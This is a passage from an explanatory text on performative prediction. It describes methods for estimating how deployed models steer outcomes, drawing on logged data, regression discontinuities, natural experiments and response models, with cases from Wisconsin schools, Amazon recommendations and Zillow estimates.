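which is the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to p. Once an analyst knows M, it can be used to evaluate any new model, by putting that model's predictions in place of p.

A model that an analyst fits to features alone, ignoring the prediction, will become less accurate when the deployed model changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate how much its loss rises when the prediction's effect is linear with strength a. Let d² be the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. If the best features-only model fits the old data perfectly, its loss on the new data rises by between (μ/2)a²d² and (γ/2)a²d², where μ and γ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. For squared loss both are 2, so the rise is exactly a²d².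 In the example with a = 0.5, d² is 0.4² = 0.16 and the rise is 0.04. The rise is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two models make the same predictions.

The remedy, called predicting from predictions, is to train a second model that takes the features and the recorded prediction as inputs and predicts the outcome. The analyst then gives this second model the new model's predictions in place of the recorded ones. The training is ordinary supervised learning, and with enough data it recovers M if the logs identify M and the second model is flexible enough to represent it.

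In one respect this is easier than most attempts to find causes in existing records. Doctors choosing treatments may respond to unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome, but a model's prediction depends only on its inputs and perhaps some random noise, so an analyst who has all the inputs knows everything that influenced it. The difficulty is the lack of overlap. In the example, the prediction is exactly 0.8 times the feature, so a regression on both could return any row of the table.

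### Three ways to identify the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three conditions under which the logs are enough to identify M. In each, the predictions vary in a way that the direct effect of the features can't reproduce.

The most dependable source of the missing overlap is randomness in the predictions, such as the noise in Wager and colleagues' method. Some firms already add noise for other reasons, such as protecting privacy. The logs then identify M for a new model as long as the old model had some chance of giving each person the predictions that the new one would give. If the noise is limited to a narrow range, the logs identify M only for models whose predictions are close to the old ones.

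Noise can also be unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think regulation prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random, although the South African lender in Karlan and Zinman's study did so in 2003.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose randomizing before any model exists. While collecting training data, an organization would give people "yes" or "no" predictions at random, act on them, and compare the outcomes of the two groups with a standard significance test. They estimate the number of people needed in each group as

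N = 3.841 × [2s − s²] ÷ [2(α₁ − α₀)²],

where α₁ and α₀ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups, s is their sum, and 3.841 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the formula gives about 190 people per group. That is too few for a reliable test, because at this size the expected difference only just reaches the cutoff, and the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes about 390. For shares of 51% and 50%, the formula gives about 19,000. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the people available. In medicine, where acting on a random prediction could mean withholding treatment, this region may include effects that matter a great deal.

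An analyst can also identify M when the deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterized. Suppose the old model predicted 0.8X + 0.1X², and the analyst knows that the direct effect of X is a straight line. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the predictions. If the average outcome in the logs is 1.0X + 0.05X², then a must be 0.5, because 0.1a = 0.05, and b must be 0.6, because b + 0.8a = 1.0.

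This works only if the direct effect is a straight line. If the direct effect could be curved, 0.05X² might be part of how viewing habits carry over, with a = 0. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that the direct relationship and the effect of predictions have no reason to share a structure. But firms train models to reproduce the relationship between features and outcomes, so a good model often curves because the outcomes do. The assumption is therefore hardest to defend for a model that predicts well, and it can't be tested from the logs.

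The third possibility is that predictions are discrete. Suppose a service only labels viewers "keen" or "not keen", with the cutoff at X = 0.5. Viewers just above and below the cutoff are nearly the same, so if average viewing jumps by 0.5 there, the label probably caused it. Regression discontinuity designs use this idea. Away from the cutoff, the slope comes from X alone. The jump gives the label's effect on viewers near the cutoff, which is the effect on all viewers only if the label affects everybody equally. The logs contain only the labels in use, so they can't show how viewers would respond to an intermediate one.

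### Tests on census data

To test the method, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took features and incomes from 195,665 Californian records in 2018 census data and simulated how predictions would change the incomes. They trained the old model on the real incomes and the new one on incomes shuffled at random among people, so that their predictions would be very different. They fitted outcomes under the old model, measured the error under the new one, and repeated each experiment ten times.

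When the old model was linear and deterministic, adding its predictions as an input made the results worse than leaving them out. The second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as in the last row of the table above, where b is 0 and a is 1.25. If the prediction's true effect were 0.5, the second model would give a slope of 1.5 instead of the correct 1.2, for a squared error of 0.09. Ignoring the prediction would give a slope of 1.0 and a squared error of 0.04.

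Each of the three conditions fixed this. Adding noise to the old model's predictions, giving the model squared and interaction terms, or rounding its predictions to four values reduced the error to that of a model trained on data from the new deployment. With about 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. In a version with neural networks, a network with three hidden units generated the direct relationship, and recording the predictions helped once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. With 5,000 records, the errors grew and became more variable as the new model's predictions moved further from the old one's.

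These simulations were designed to satisfy the conditions, so they show that the method works when the conditions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. Further tests on income, travel time and credit data are more informative because the second model was deliberately given the wrong form. Its accuracy stayed close to the ideal until the old and new predictions were almost unrelated. However, when predictions had very little effect on outcomes, including the predictions in the model slightly reduced accuracy. A prediction usually correlates with the outcome because it is a good prediction, and an analyst whose model has the wrong form could mistake that correlation for evidence that the prediction changed the outcome.

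### Filling the risk table from the logs

In the earlier example with two groups of viewers, the old model forecast 50% for everyone, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B watched the clip. Suppose the service had added noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to those forecasts, and the logs showed that each extra point raised the chance of watching by two thirds of a point in both groups. For group A, the fitted response function is

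M(A, p) = 0.6 + (2/3)(p − 0.5),

and for group B it starts from 0.4 instead. Putting in the new model's forecasts of 80% and 20% gives viewing of 80% and 20%. The analyst can now calculate both risks on the new data, 0.25 for the old model and 0.16 for the new one, before anybody has launched it. The two risks on the old data come from scoring the models on the logs. Together they give a learning gain of −0.03 and a steering gain of 0.12, as the experiment did.

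The estimate is much less precise than the experiment's. With 10,000 viewers, the standard error of the response is about 0.1. The steering gain is 0.18 times the response, so its standard error is about 0.018, compared with 0.004 in the experiment with 10,000 viewers in each arm.

The straight-line assumption is a bigger worry. The new forecasts are 30 points from the old ones, or six standard deviations of the noise. Suppose moving a forecast more than 15 points from 50% has no further effect on viewers. Viewing would then reach only 70% and 30%, and the steering gain would be 0.06, half the estimate. Only about one viewer in 370 would have received a forecast that far from 50%, so the logs would contain almost no evidence of this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method for small updates and moving toward a very different model in stages.

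For yes-or-no outcomes, M is enough to calculate the Brier score, because the probability of the outcome also determines its variance. For numerical outcomes, the analyst can train the second model to predict the loss itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the same conditions apply.

If none of the conditions holds, the logs may still limit the steering gain to a range. In the one-feature example, an analyst who is confident that a is between 0 and 0.5 can conclude that the steering gain is between 0 and 0.04. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds for a new decision policy by assuming that average outcomes can't change too sharply between similar people. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, 2021) uses such ranges to choose new rules for pretrial risk scores, which are deterministic so that people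 can inspect them. The method picks the rule whose worst case is least bad, which keeps it close to the existing rule where the data are uninformative.

Logs can also capture the effect of friends' predictions, which randomizing individuals misses. Suppose a viewer's outcome rises by 0.5 for each unit of their own prediction and by 0.2 for each unit of their friends' average prediction. If friends are similar enough to receive the same predictions, the method estimates a combined effect of 0.7. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this is correct for a new model that also treats friends alike, whereas changing one person's prediction at a time would give 0.5. The logs lose this advantage if their variation comes from separate noise for each person, because friends then no longer receive the same predictions.

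### Recording what people did with the prediction

A prediction often affects outcomes only through the action someone takes in response. For example, a hospital's risk score may affect a patient only through the treatment a doctor chooses. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows that recording the action can then make up for the lack of outcomes under the new model. The analyst uses the old logs to learn how outcomes depend on the features and the treatment. To work out average outcomes under the new model, the analyst then only needs to know which treatments doctors would choose after seeing its scores.

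A hospital can learn how a new score would affect doctors' treatment decisions without changing anyone's care. One doctor sees the score and writes down a treatment, while a second doctor, who hasn't seen it, decides how to treat the patient. A hospital that already uses a score can also ask doctors for their intended treatment before showing them the score. Their answers provide a baseline without predictions while the system stays in use.

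*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same idea to forecasting. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Then no single published probability can be right, but the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

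The action needs overlap too, meaning that the logs must include similar people who did and did not receive it. In Boeken and colleagues' simulated example, about half of people would suffer a bad outcome without the system. An alarm that triggers treatment for high-risk people reduces this to about 3%. A model retrained on the resulting data underestimates the risk, and the method correctly predicts, before launch, that switching to the retrained model would raise the rate by 47 percentage points. But every high-risk person in the logs received treatment, so the method has to estimate what would happen to them without it by extending a curve fitted to low-risk people. By Boeken and colleagues' own condition, the data alone would not identify the effect.

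Human discretion can supply the missing variation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a county where a risk score determined which defendants the system recommended for supervised release, but judges had wide discretion, so defendants with the same score could receive different decisions. However, judges also see the defendant in court, and whatever sways them may also be related to whether the defendant returns for trial. Discretion therefore helps only if the logs include the information behind it, or if the differences between judges are unrelated to the defendants.

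### Choosing well without the full response function

Even with perfectly randomized data, a response function of the wrong form can be useless. Kim and Perdomo give an example with two kinds of people, x = 1 and x = −1, and two possible predictions, 1 and −1. The chance of the outcome is 0.5 + βx × prediction. If β is 0.3, the chance is 80% when the prediction matches the person's type and 20% when it doesn't. A logistic regression with separate terms for the type and the prediction forecasts 50% in every case, however much data it is fitted to, because neither term alone changes the average chance. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test would also fail because it compares overall outcomes and so assumes that the effect is the same for everyone.

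In this example, adding one term for the combination fixes the regression. Real responses may be too complicated to model in full, so Kim and Perdomo aim for a model that is good enough for making decisions. They start from a list of decision rules and a list of goals, such as accurate forecasts or as many graduations as possible, written as loss functions. A performative omnipredictor is a model of the response that leads to a decision roughly as good as the best rule on the list, for every goal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this is a weaker requirement than identifying the whole response, because the model only has to be right about what affects the choice.

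To build such a model, Kim and Perdomo repeatedly look for a goal and a rule for which the model mispredicts the average loss, and correct the model each time they find such a pair. They also check the rules the model recommends. In the example, the 50% forecast would fail immediately, because it implies matching and mismatching predictions do equally well. They prove that the process ends after a limited number of corrections and that the resulting model can be fairly simple even if the true response is extremely complex.

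An omnipredictor still needs data in which predictions were assigned at random. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn one from ordinary logs. With randomized data, someone who only wants the steering gain of one candidate model may not need a response function. Suppose a service assigns one of ten forecasts at random to each of 10,000 viewers. About 1,000 of them will receive the forecast that the candidate would have given, and their average loss directly estimates the candidate's performative risk. But the service has to act on many bad forecasts to collect those 1,000 records.

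### What to log

A firm that wants to estimate steering later should keep more than features and outcomes.

| What to record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The prediction that people saw or acted on, after any noise or rounding | This is the cause whose effect the analyst wants to measure |
| Every feature the model used, as it stood at the time | A missing feature may have influenced both the prediction and the outcome |
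| The probability of each possible prediction, if chance played a part | Some predictions were likelier than others, and the analyst has to weight the records accordingly |
| The model version and the date | Other changes may coincide with a new deployment |
| The action that followed, and any other information behind it | People with the same prediction may have been treated differently |
| Which outcomes are missing, and why | The people with recorded outcomes may not be typical |

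Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions that were in use when the data were collected. A firm that kept its model and features can reconstruct deterministic predictions later, but it can't recreate random noise it didn't save or find out what a doctor would have done without the prediction.

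## Using thresholds, shocks and variation over time

Even without randomization, the comparisons that logs usually lack can arise by accident. A cutoff may separate people who are almost the same, an outside event may send many people to one product but not another, or a platform may treat two similar users differently because it retains information from the past.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

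A regression discontinuity design, introduced in the previous section, uses the jump in outcomes at a cutoff to estimate the effect of the label that changes there. Suppose a school labels students "high risk" when their predicted chance of graduating falls below some number. To measure the jump in graduation rates, an analyst fits a straight line on each side, using only students in a narrow band around the cutoff:

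outcome = a + τB + c(s − s*) + dB(s − s*) + noise.

Here s is the score, s* is the cutoff, and B is 1 for people below the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. The slope is c above the cutoff and c + d below it. The jump τ, the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, is the average effect of the label on people there.

The design assumes that average outcomes would change smoothly with the score around the cutoff if everybody had the same label. This fails if people can move a score across the cutoff, for example if a teacher adjusts records to get extra help for a favorite student. It also fails if something else changes at the same score. An analyst can check whether scores pile up on one side of the cutoff and whether students on the two sides have similar backgrounds. These checks can't rule out a difference in something nobody recorded.

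### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design on a state system that estimates each middle school student's chance of graduating on time. School counselors use the results to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The system publishes the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk. A student is labeled high risk if the estimate plus a margin of error is below 0.785, low risk if the estimate minus the margin is above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The margin is nearly always about 0.03, so the cutoffs are at estimates of about 0.755 and 0.815.

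The system ranks students fairly well. Among roughly 215,000 eighth graders, nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and under 70% of those labeled high risk. To test whether the labels had any effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

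| Change in label | Students in the band | Effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect, or with slight harm. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a 75% interval, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero, though that is a much weaker standard than usual. Detecting a true effect of 4.8 points with 80% probability would take about four times as many students near the cutoff.

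The design passed its checks. Scores didn't pile up at either cutoff, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. But doubling the width of the band, which brought in 3,461 students, halved the estimated effect of the high-risk label to 2.4 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 7.3. Among girls, the estimate was close to zero, with an interval of about 10 points either way.

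Even a precise estimate would not show how the label worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no set rules for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did. Counselors can also see the score itself. If they give slightly more help for each slightly lower score, the effect of that help produces no jump at the threshold, so the design doesn't detect it.

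Interference could distort the result in the other direction. If counselors have a fixed amount of time, giving more attention to students just below the cutoff may leave less for students just above it. If this raises the graduation rate by 2.4 points just below the cutoff and lowers it by 2.4 points just above, the jump at the cutoff would be 4.8 points, even though the label had no benefit on average.

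Perdomo and colleagues also looked for effects away from the cutoffs by predicting from predictions, the method described in the previous section. The state retrains its models every year, so students with the same features can get different scores in different years. The researchers trained one model on the features alone and another on the features plus the system's scores and labels. Both models had a squared loss of 0.052 (interval 0.050 to 0.054). The researchers concede that the changes from year to year may not be random enough for the test to work.

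The test was also unlikely to detect an effect of the size at issue. About 11% of students get the high-risk label. If the label raised each of these students' chances by 4.8 percentage points, knowing the label could improve the squared loss by at most 0.048² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.0002. That is a tenth of the margin of error on either model's loss.

The study also casts doubt on how much a learning gain would help students here. Perdomo and colleagues compared a model that used only facts about schools and districts with one that also used individual records. Among the 11% of students each model ranked most at risk, 68% graduated in the simpler model's group and 61% in the other's. Both rates could rise substantially, so the researchers argue that the same help would add about as many graduates in either group.

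### A surge in demand on Amazon

An outside event can supply a comparison where there is no cutoff. Suppose a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway, so the click doesn't show that the recommendation caused the view. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, distinguish such "convenience clicks" from "causal clicks", which lead to views that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

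Their idea was to find days when visits to one product surged while interest in the products recommended beside it stayed the same. The extra visitors then bring no extra demand for the recommended products, so any extra clicks on the recommendations must be causal. The causal click rate is

extra clicks on recommendations ÷ extra visits to the product.

Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits a week, and 12 of them lead to a click on a recommendation. A surge brings 200 more visits but only 6 more clicks, so the causal rate is 3%. At that rate, the ordinary 100 visits would produce 3 causal clicks, a quarter of the 12 logged.

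Sharma and colleagues used browsing records from 2.1 million users of a Microsoft toolbar, covering 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. They found 4,774 surges, which were days when a product's visits were at least five times each of its usual number, the previous day's number and the previous week's average. To check that interest in the recommended products was steady, they used direct visits, such as those from search. They dropped a surge if direct visits to any recommended product had varied over the week by more than 30% of the surge's size, which left about 90% of the surges.

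The causal click rate was about 3%, so at most about a quarter of the clicks on recommendations were causal. The quarter is an upper bound because the calculation applies the 3% rate to every ordinary visit, including visits by people who would have found the recommended product anyway. Sharma and colleagues add that if Amazon had removed all its recommendations, shoppers would have searched harder, so the recommender's total effect was probably smaller still.

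The bound holds for ordinary shoppers only if they respond to recommendations as visitors during a surge do. Someone who comes to buy a book they just heard about on television may ignore everything else on the page, in which case surges understate the causal rate for people who are browsing. A sale could also lower the estimate by making the recommended products look expensive. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of discounts in the price histories of 30 products, and excluding the holiday season made no significant difference. But surges were more common for popular products and e-books, and visitors during them had unusually strong interests in the product's category. The test for steady demand also tends to select recommendations that few people want, which lowers the estimated rate.

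A rough comparison with an experiment lends the estimate some support. About 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations of all kinds. If recommendations caused a quarter of those, they caused roughly 8% of all visits. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2012 trial with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, in which recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. However, the estimate of a quarter comes from Amazon in 2013 and 2014 and covers only one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought", which wasn't personalized to the shopper.

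### Published house-price estimates

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimate of each home's value called the Zestimate. Buyers and sellers can see it, so an error in it may change the price it is meant to predict. In *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, Yu studied 120,482 homes sold in and around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, and found that sale prices responded to outside shocks to the Zestimate. People seemed to rely on it more when their private information made it hard to agree on a price.

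*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compared similar homes whose Zestimates were too high and too low. Initial asking prices differed by 1.4% between the two groups. Among homes with the same asking price, sale prices differed by 1.2%. The study estimates the market's reliance on the Zestimate at between 0.1 and 0.5, so a Zestimate that is 10% too high would raise the sale price by 1% to 5%.

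Moving prices a fraction k of the way toward the estimates multiplies the squared error by (1 − k)², as an earlier section showed. Across this range, steering could therefore have removed anywhere from 19% to 75% of the squared error that Zillow would have had if nobody had seen its estimates. The matching is the weak point, because Zillow's model may pick up real advantages of a home that the researchers didn't record. If it does, some of the apparent errors reflect real differences in value, and those homes would have sold for more anyway.

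Zillow may also revise a Zestimate after the seller sets an asking price. Comparing the revised estimate with the sale price credits the model for information that came from the seller.

These revisions create a loop because the estimate influences the asking price, which influences the next estimate. *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* found that the effect at each stage of a sale was sizable but less than one for one, so an error shrinks with each round. If each round halved an error, about 6% of it would remain after four rounds. The paper also used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment and found that the disturbance to the market faded within a few months.

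A prediction that moves prices can still help the people who see it. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* estimates that the Zestimate benefits both buyers and sellers on average, mainly because sellers who are less uncertain about their home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it. Carnegie Mellon University puts the gains at 5.4% for buyers and 4.2% for sellers, based on more than 4,000 listings in Pittsburgh in 2019. These figures come from a model of how buyers and sellers behave, so they depend more on modeling assumptions than the comparisons above do.

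### Using repeated interaction

Platforms deal with the same people week after week, and this history can make up for the lack of randomness in their predictions. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, treat a platform as a controller, like a thermostat that keeps adjusting to the temperature it measures. Their model has two equations:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ,

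uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁).

A person's viewing in week t, xₜ, depends on their viewing the previous week, the platform's last action uₜ₋₁ (such as which videos it recommended), and outside shocks ξₜ (such as news events). The platform chooses its next action based on the person's latest viewing and its own last action. The aim is to learn g, the effect of the platform's action on viewing.

An analyst needs to compare people who watched the same amount last week but got different recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that such comparisons exist under two conditions, even if the platform never acts at random. First, independent outside shocks must affect viewing in two consecutive weeks and be able to move it to any level. Second, the platform must be responsive, meaning roughly that changes in viewing carry through to its later actions and can produce any action.

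To see why two shocks help, suppose viewing and recommendations both count in hours above average and follow these rules:

viewing = 0.6 × last week's viewing + 0.5 × last recommendation + shock,

recommendation = 0.8 × latest viewing + 0.5 × previous recommendation.

Two viewers, Ana and Ben, start out the same. In week 1 a shock makes Ana watch 2 hours more than Ben, so her recommendation is 1.6 higher. Normally she would then watch 2 hours more in week 2 as well, but a second shock cancels the difference, and they watch the same amount. Because each recommendation depends partly on the previous one, Ana's next recommendation is still 0.8 higher than Ben's. In week 3 she watches 0.4 hours more. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives the correct effect of recommendations on viewing, 0.5.

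Without the second shock, no viewer like Ana would match a viewer like Ben in week 2. If the platform had no memory, two matched viewers would get the same recommendation after week 2, so there would be no difference in recommendations to compare.

If all the relationships are straight lines, a longer record can replace the second shock. Suppose only the first shock occurs, and Ana then watches 2 hours more than Ben in week 2 and 2.4 hours more in week 3. In the first week, each extra hour of viewing raised the recommendation by 0.8 and the next week's viewing by 1 hour. At those rates, her 2 extra hours in week 2 should have raised the next recommendation by 1.6 and week 3's viewing by 2 hours. Both actually rose by 2.4, so the recommendation was 0.8 higher than expected and viewing was 0.4 hours higher. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 again gives an effect of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues' two-stage regression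 does this calculation for many people and many kinds of content at once.

The method relies heavily on the assumption that older viewing affects current viewing only through last week's viewing and the platform's last action. If each extra hour in week 1 also directly added 0.1 hours in week 3, Ana would watch 0.6 hours more than Ben in the first example, and the estimate would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because platforms retrain often on recent data, and because an analyst can include lasting habits in the description of each week. But frequent retraining only reduces how much the platform's actions depend on older viewing, which may still directly affect what people watch.

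An analyst can check the assumption by adjusting for more of the past and seeing whether the estimate changes, but few people share the same long history. Cheng and colleagues tried this with avocado sales in two US regions from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action and sales as the response. They classed both as high or low. After adjusting for one past period of sales, they estimated that high prices reduced sales by about 15%, and adjusting for three periods gave nearly the same estimate. When they adjusted for nine, 26% of the data had histories that never occurred with a high price. The example shows how quickly comparable cases run out, but it can't show that the estimate is right, because nobody knows the true effect of price.

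Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender, using one simulated user and 751 recommendations. The user rated a topic one point higher if it had appeared in the last three recommendations, which broke the assumption of a one-step memory. For one topic, the method estimated an average rating of 4.74, and the researchers calculated the true value as 4.76. Their calculation seems to ignore the simulator's cap of 5 on ratings. Allowing for the cap gives about 4.7, which is still close to the estimate. The estimate was less accurate for a version of the recommender that had stopped learning. The researchers did not test the method on a real platform's records, so it remains unknown whether natural shocks there are large enough for the method to be useful.

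### From an effect on outcomes to a steering gain

These studies measure effects on graduation, clicks and viewing, but they don't calculate the steering gain. For yes-or-no outcomes, the conversion rule gives the steering gain as the average of (change in outcome probability) × (2 × prediction − 1).

At Wisconsin's high-risk cutoff, the score is about 0.755, and the estimated effect of a high-risk label compared with a moderate-risk one is 0.048. The steering gain there is 0.048 × 0.51 = 0.024, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.059. The estimate is positive because students at this cutoff are labeled high-risk even though their forecast still favors graduation by three to one. If the label leads to extra help and more of them graduate, the forecast looks more accurate, even though the label looks mistaken.

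The steering gain has the opposite sign in the Amazon example. Suppose a model forecasts that 12% of a page's visitors will view a recommended product, and 12% do. If the recommendation causes a quarter of those views, 9% of visitors would have viewed the product without it. The steering gain is then 0.03 × (0.24 − 1) = −0.023. The recommendation makes the forecast exactly right but raises the loss from 0.083 to 0.106, as with the shopping promotion in an earlier section.

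### Extending a local effect to everyone

The 0.024 applies to students at the cutoff, while the steering gain for a whole deployment is an average over everyone. Multiplying 0.024 by the share of students labeled high risk (11%) would not give that average, even if the label helped them all equally, because their forecasts differ. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students who had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. Both groups would count as high risk. If extra help raised everyone's chance by 4.8 points, the loss would rise by 0.014 for the White students and fall by 0.010 for the non-White students.

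The effect itself may also vary with the score. Suppose the high-risk students fall into three equal groups, with forecasts of 70%, 50% and 30%, and the label's effect at 70% is the 4.8 points measured near the cutoff. The study has no evidence about the effect at 50% or 30%, so all the following cases fit it equally well:

| Effect at forecasts of 70%, 50% and 30% (points) | Average steering gain |
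|---|---|
| 4.8, 2.4 and 0 | +0.006 |
| 4.8, 4.8 and 4.8 | 0 |
| 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6 | −0.006 |

So even the sign of the overall steering gain depends on what happens far from the cutoff. The difference between the two slopes, d, gives some indication of this because it measures how the effect changes with the score. But a slope estimated from a band only 0.02 wide is too imprecise to project down to a score of 0.3. Wisconsin's other cutoff doesn't help much either, because it separates a different pair of labels.

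An analyst can instead report a range. If the label raises each student's chance by between 0 and 10 points, the average steering gain for the three groups lies between −0.013 and +0.013. For the Amazon study, Sharma and colleagues suggest reweighting the results to match the mix of products and shoppers in ordinary traffic. Reweighting would require more data, and it can correct only for differences that the logs record.

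Some decisions depend on the local effect. Suppose Wisconsin raised the high-risk cutoff by 0.01 and changed nothing else. Only students with scores just above the old cutoff would be relabeled, and the study estimates the effect for students like them. If counselors could help the extra students without taking time from others, the steering gain would be about 0.024 for each relabeled student, with the same wide interval. A new model that reordered students throughout the range would change labels far from the cutoff, where the study has no comparisons.

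## Predicting the steering effect of a model not yet deployed

The data D(θ) won't exist until somebody deploys the new model θ, so forecasting its steering gain requires a response model, a rule that maps any candidate model to the data it would produce. The response function M is such a rule when predictions change only outcomes and the logs identify the effect. Other response models also account for people changing their features, and they extend to predictions that nobody has tried.

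### Two deployments and a third

A fitness app forecasts how many workouts its users will do in a month and gives everyone the same number. Users average 12 workouts when it forecasts 10, and 13 when it forecasts 12. The company is now considering a forecast of 14.

The simplest response model is a straight line through the two known points, mean = 7 + 0.5 × forecast. Under this model, deploying the new forecast of 14 would produce a mean of 14, matching the forecast exactly. If users vary around the mean equally under every forecast, this variation adds the same amount to every squared loss and cancels out of both gains. In the data collected while the forecast of 10 was deployed, the mean is 12, so the forecasts of 10 and 14 are both off by 2 and the learning gain is 4 − 4 = 0. Moving the mean from 12 to 14 would lower the new forecast's squared loss by 4, so the steering gain is 4.

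But users may not have time for more than 13 workouts. A response that rises to 13 and then levels off fits both deployments equally well. The forecast of 14 would then be 1 above the mean, for a steering gain of 4 − 1 = 3.

| | Linear response | Response levels off at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome for a forecast of 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Steering gain compared with forecasting 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Steering gain compared with forecasting 12 | 1 | 0 |

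The learning gain is zero from either starting point. If the app currently forecasts 12, whether the change brings any improvement depends on the choice of response model.

### Shifting and stretching the data

The straight line is an example of a location family, in which a deployment shifts the data by an amount proportional to the model's parameters. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, study the wider class of location-scale families, in which a deployment can also stretch the data:

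data under θ = μ₀ + μθ + (Σ₀ + Σ(θ)) × z₀.

Here z₀ is a random draw from a fixed distribution with mean zero, μ sets the shift, and Σ(θ) sets the stretch. In the fitness app, μ₀ is 7 and μ is 0.5.

Stretching matters because it changes how predictable people are. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a higher forecast spreads outcomes out more without changing their average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is half the forecast, a forecast of 10 has an expected squared loss of 5² = 25. A forecast of 8 misses the average by 2, but it lowers the standard deviation to 4, so its expected loss is 2² + 4² = 20.

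Miller and colleagues fit a location family by deploying many randomly chosen models and regressing the resulting data on the models' parameters to estimate μ. They also collect baseline data under a model whose parameters are all zero. Adding a candidate's estimated shift to each baseline record simulates the data that candidate would produce, so the analyst can calculate its steering gain without deploying it. In a simulation of credit scoring, this method found a good model with a few thousand samples, while a trial-and-error search had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants responded by a linear shift, which is the form the fitted response model assumed.

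In a location family, the zero model has no performative effect by definition, but an app's users may react differently to a forecast of zero workouts than to no forecast.

Two response models can predict the same average outcome but different steering gains. If everyone moves 30% of the way toward their prediction, as in an earlier section, the squared error falls to 0.49 of its original level. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, describe a self-fulfilling response in which some share of people do exactly what the model predicts and the rest ignore it. If that share is 30%, the average outcome moves just as far, but the squared error falls only to 0.70 of its original level. Starting from an error of 100, the steering gain is 51 in the first case and 30 in the second. For numerical outcomes, an analyst therefore has to model how the whole distribution responds.

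### People who weigh benefit against cost

A response model can also start from individuals' motives. In strategic classification, people who know how a model scores them choose new features x′ to maximize

benefit of having x′ under model θ − cost of changing from x to x′.

Suppose a lender forecasts the amount an applicant will repay as θ times a single feature. Changing the feature by an amount c costs the applicant ½mc², where m measures how hard it is to change. An applicant who wants a high forecast keeps changing the feature until a further change would cost more than it gains, which happens at c = θ/m. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so this is again a location family, but here the shift is derived from the applicants' incentives.

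The forecast of the steering gain depends heavily on m. Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, give an example in which applicants' repayments stay the same when they change their features. With a feature that has mean 0 and variance 1, and a true weight of 1, the loss beyond irreducible noise is

(1 − θ)² + θ⁴/m².

The last term is the loss caused by gaming, so the steering gain is −θ⁴/m² compared with a situation where applicants don't know the model. A lender that assumes m = 1 would choose θ = 0.59 and expect a loss of 0.29. If changing the feature is only a quarter as hard as assumed (m = 0.25), the loss will be 2.10, which is worse than the 1.00 from forecasting the average for everyone. The lender could correct this error by subtracting a constant from every forecast, because all applicants game by the same amount, but this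 wouldn't work if some found gaming easier than others.

Experiments can measure how hard it is for people to change the behavior a model uses. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) used randomly assigned experiments in Kenya to estimate this for various kinds of phone use, which digital lenders use to score borrowers. In the field, decision rules that allowed for this difficulty performed substantially better than standard machine learning.

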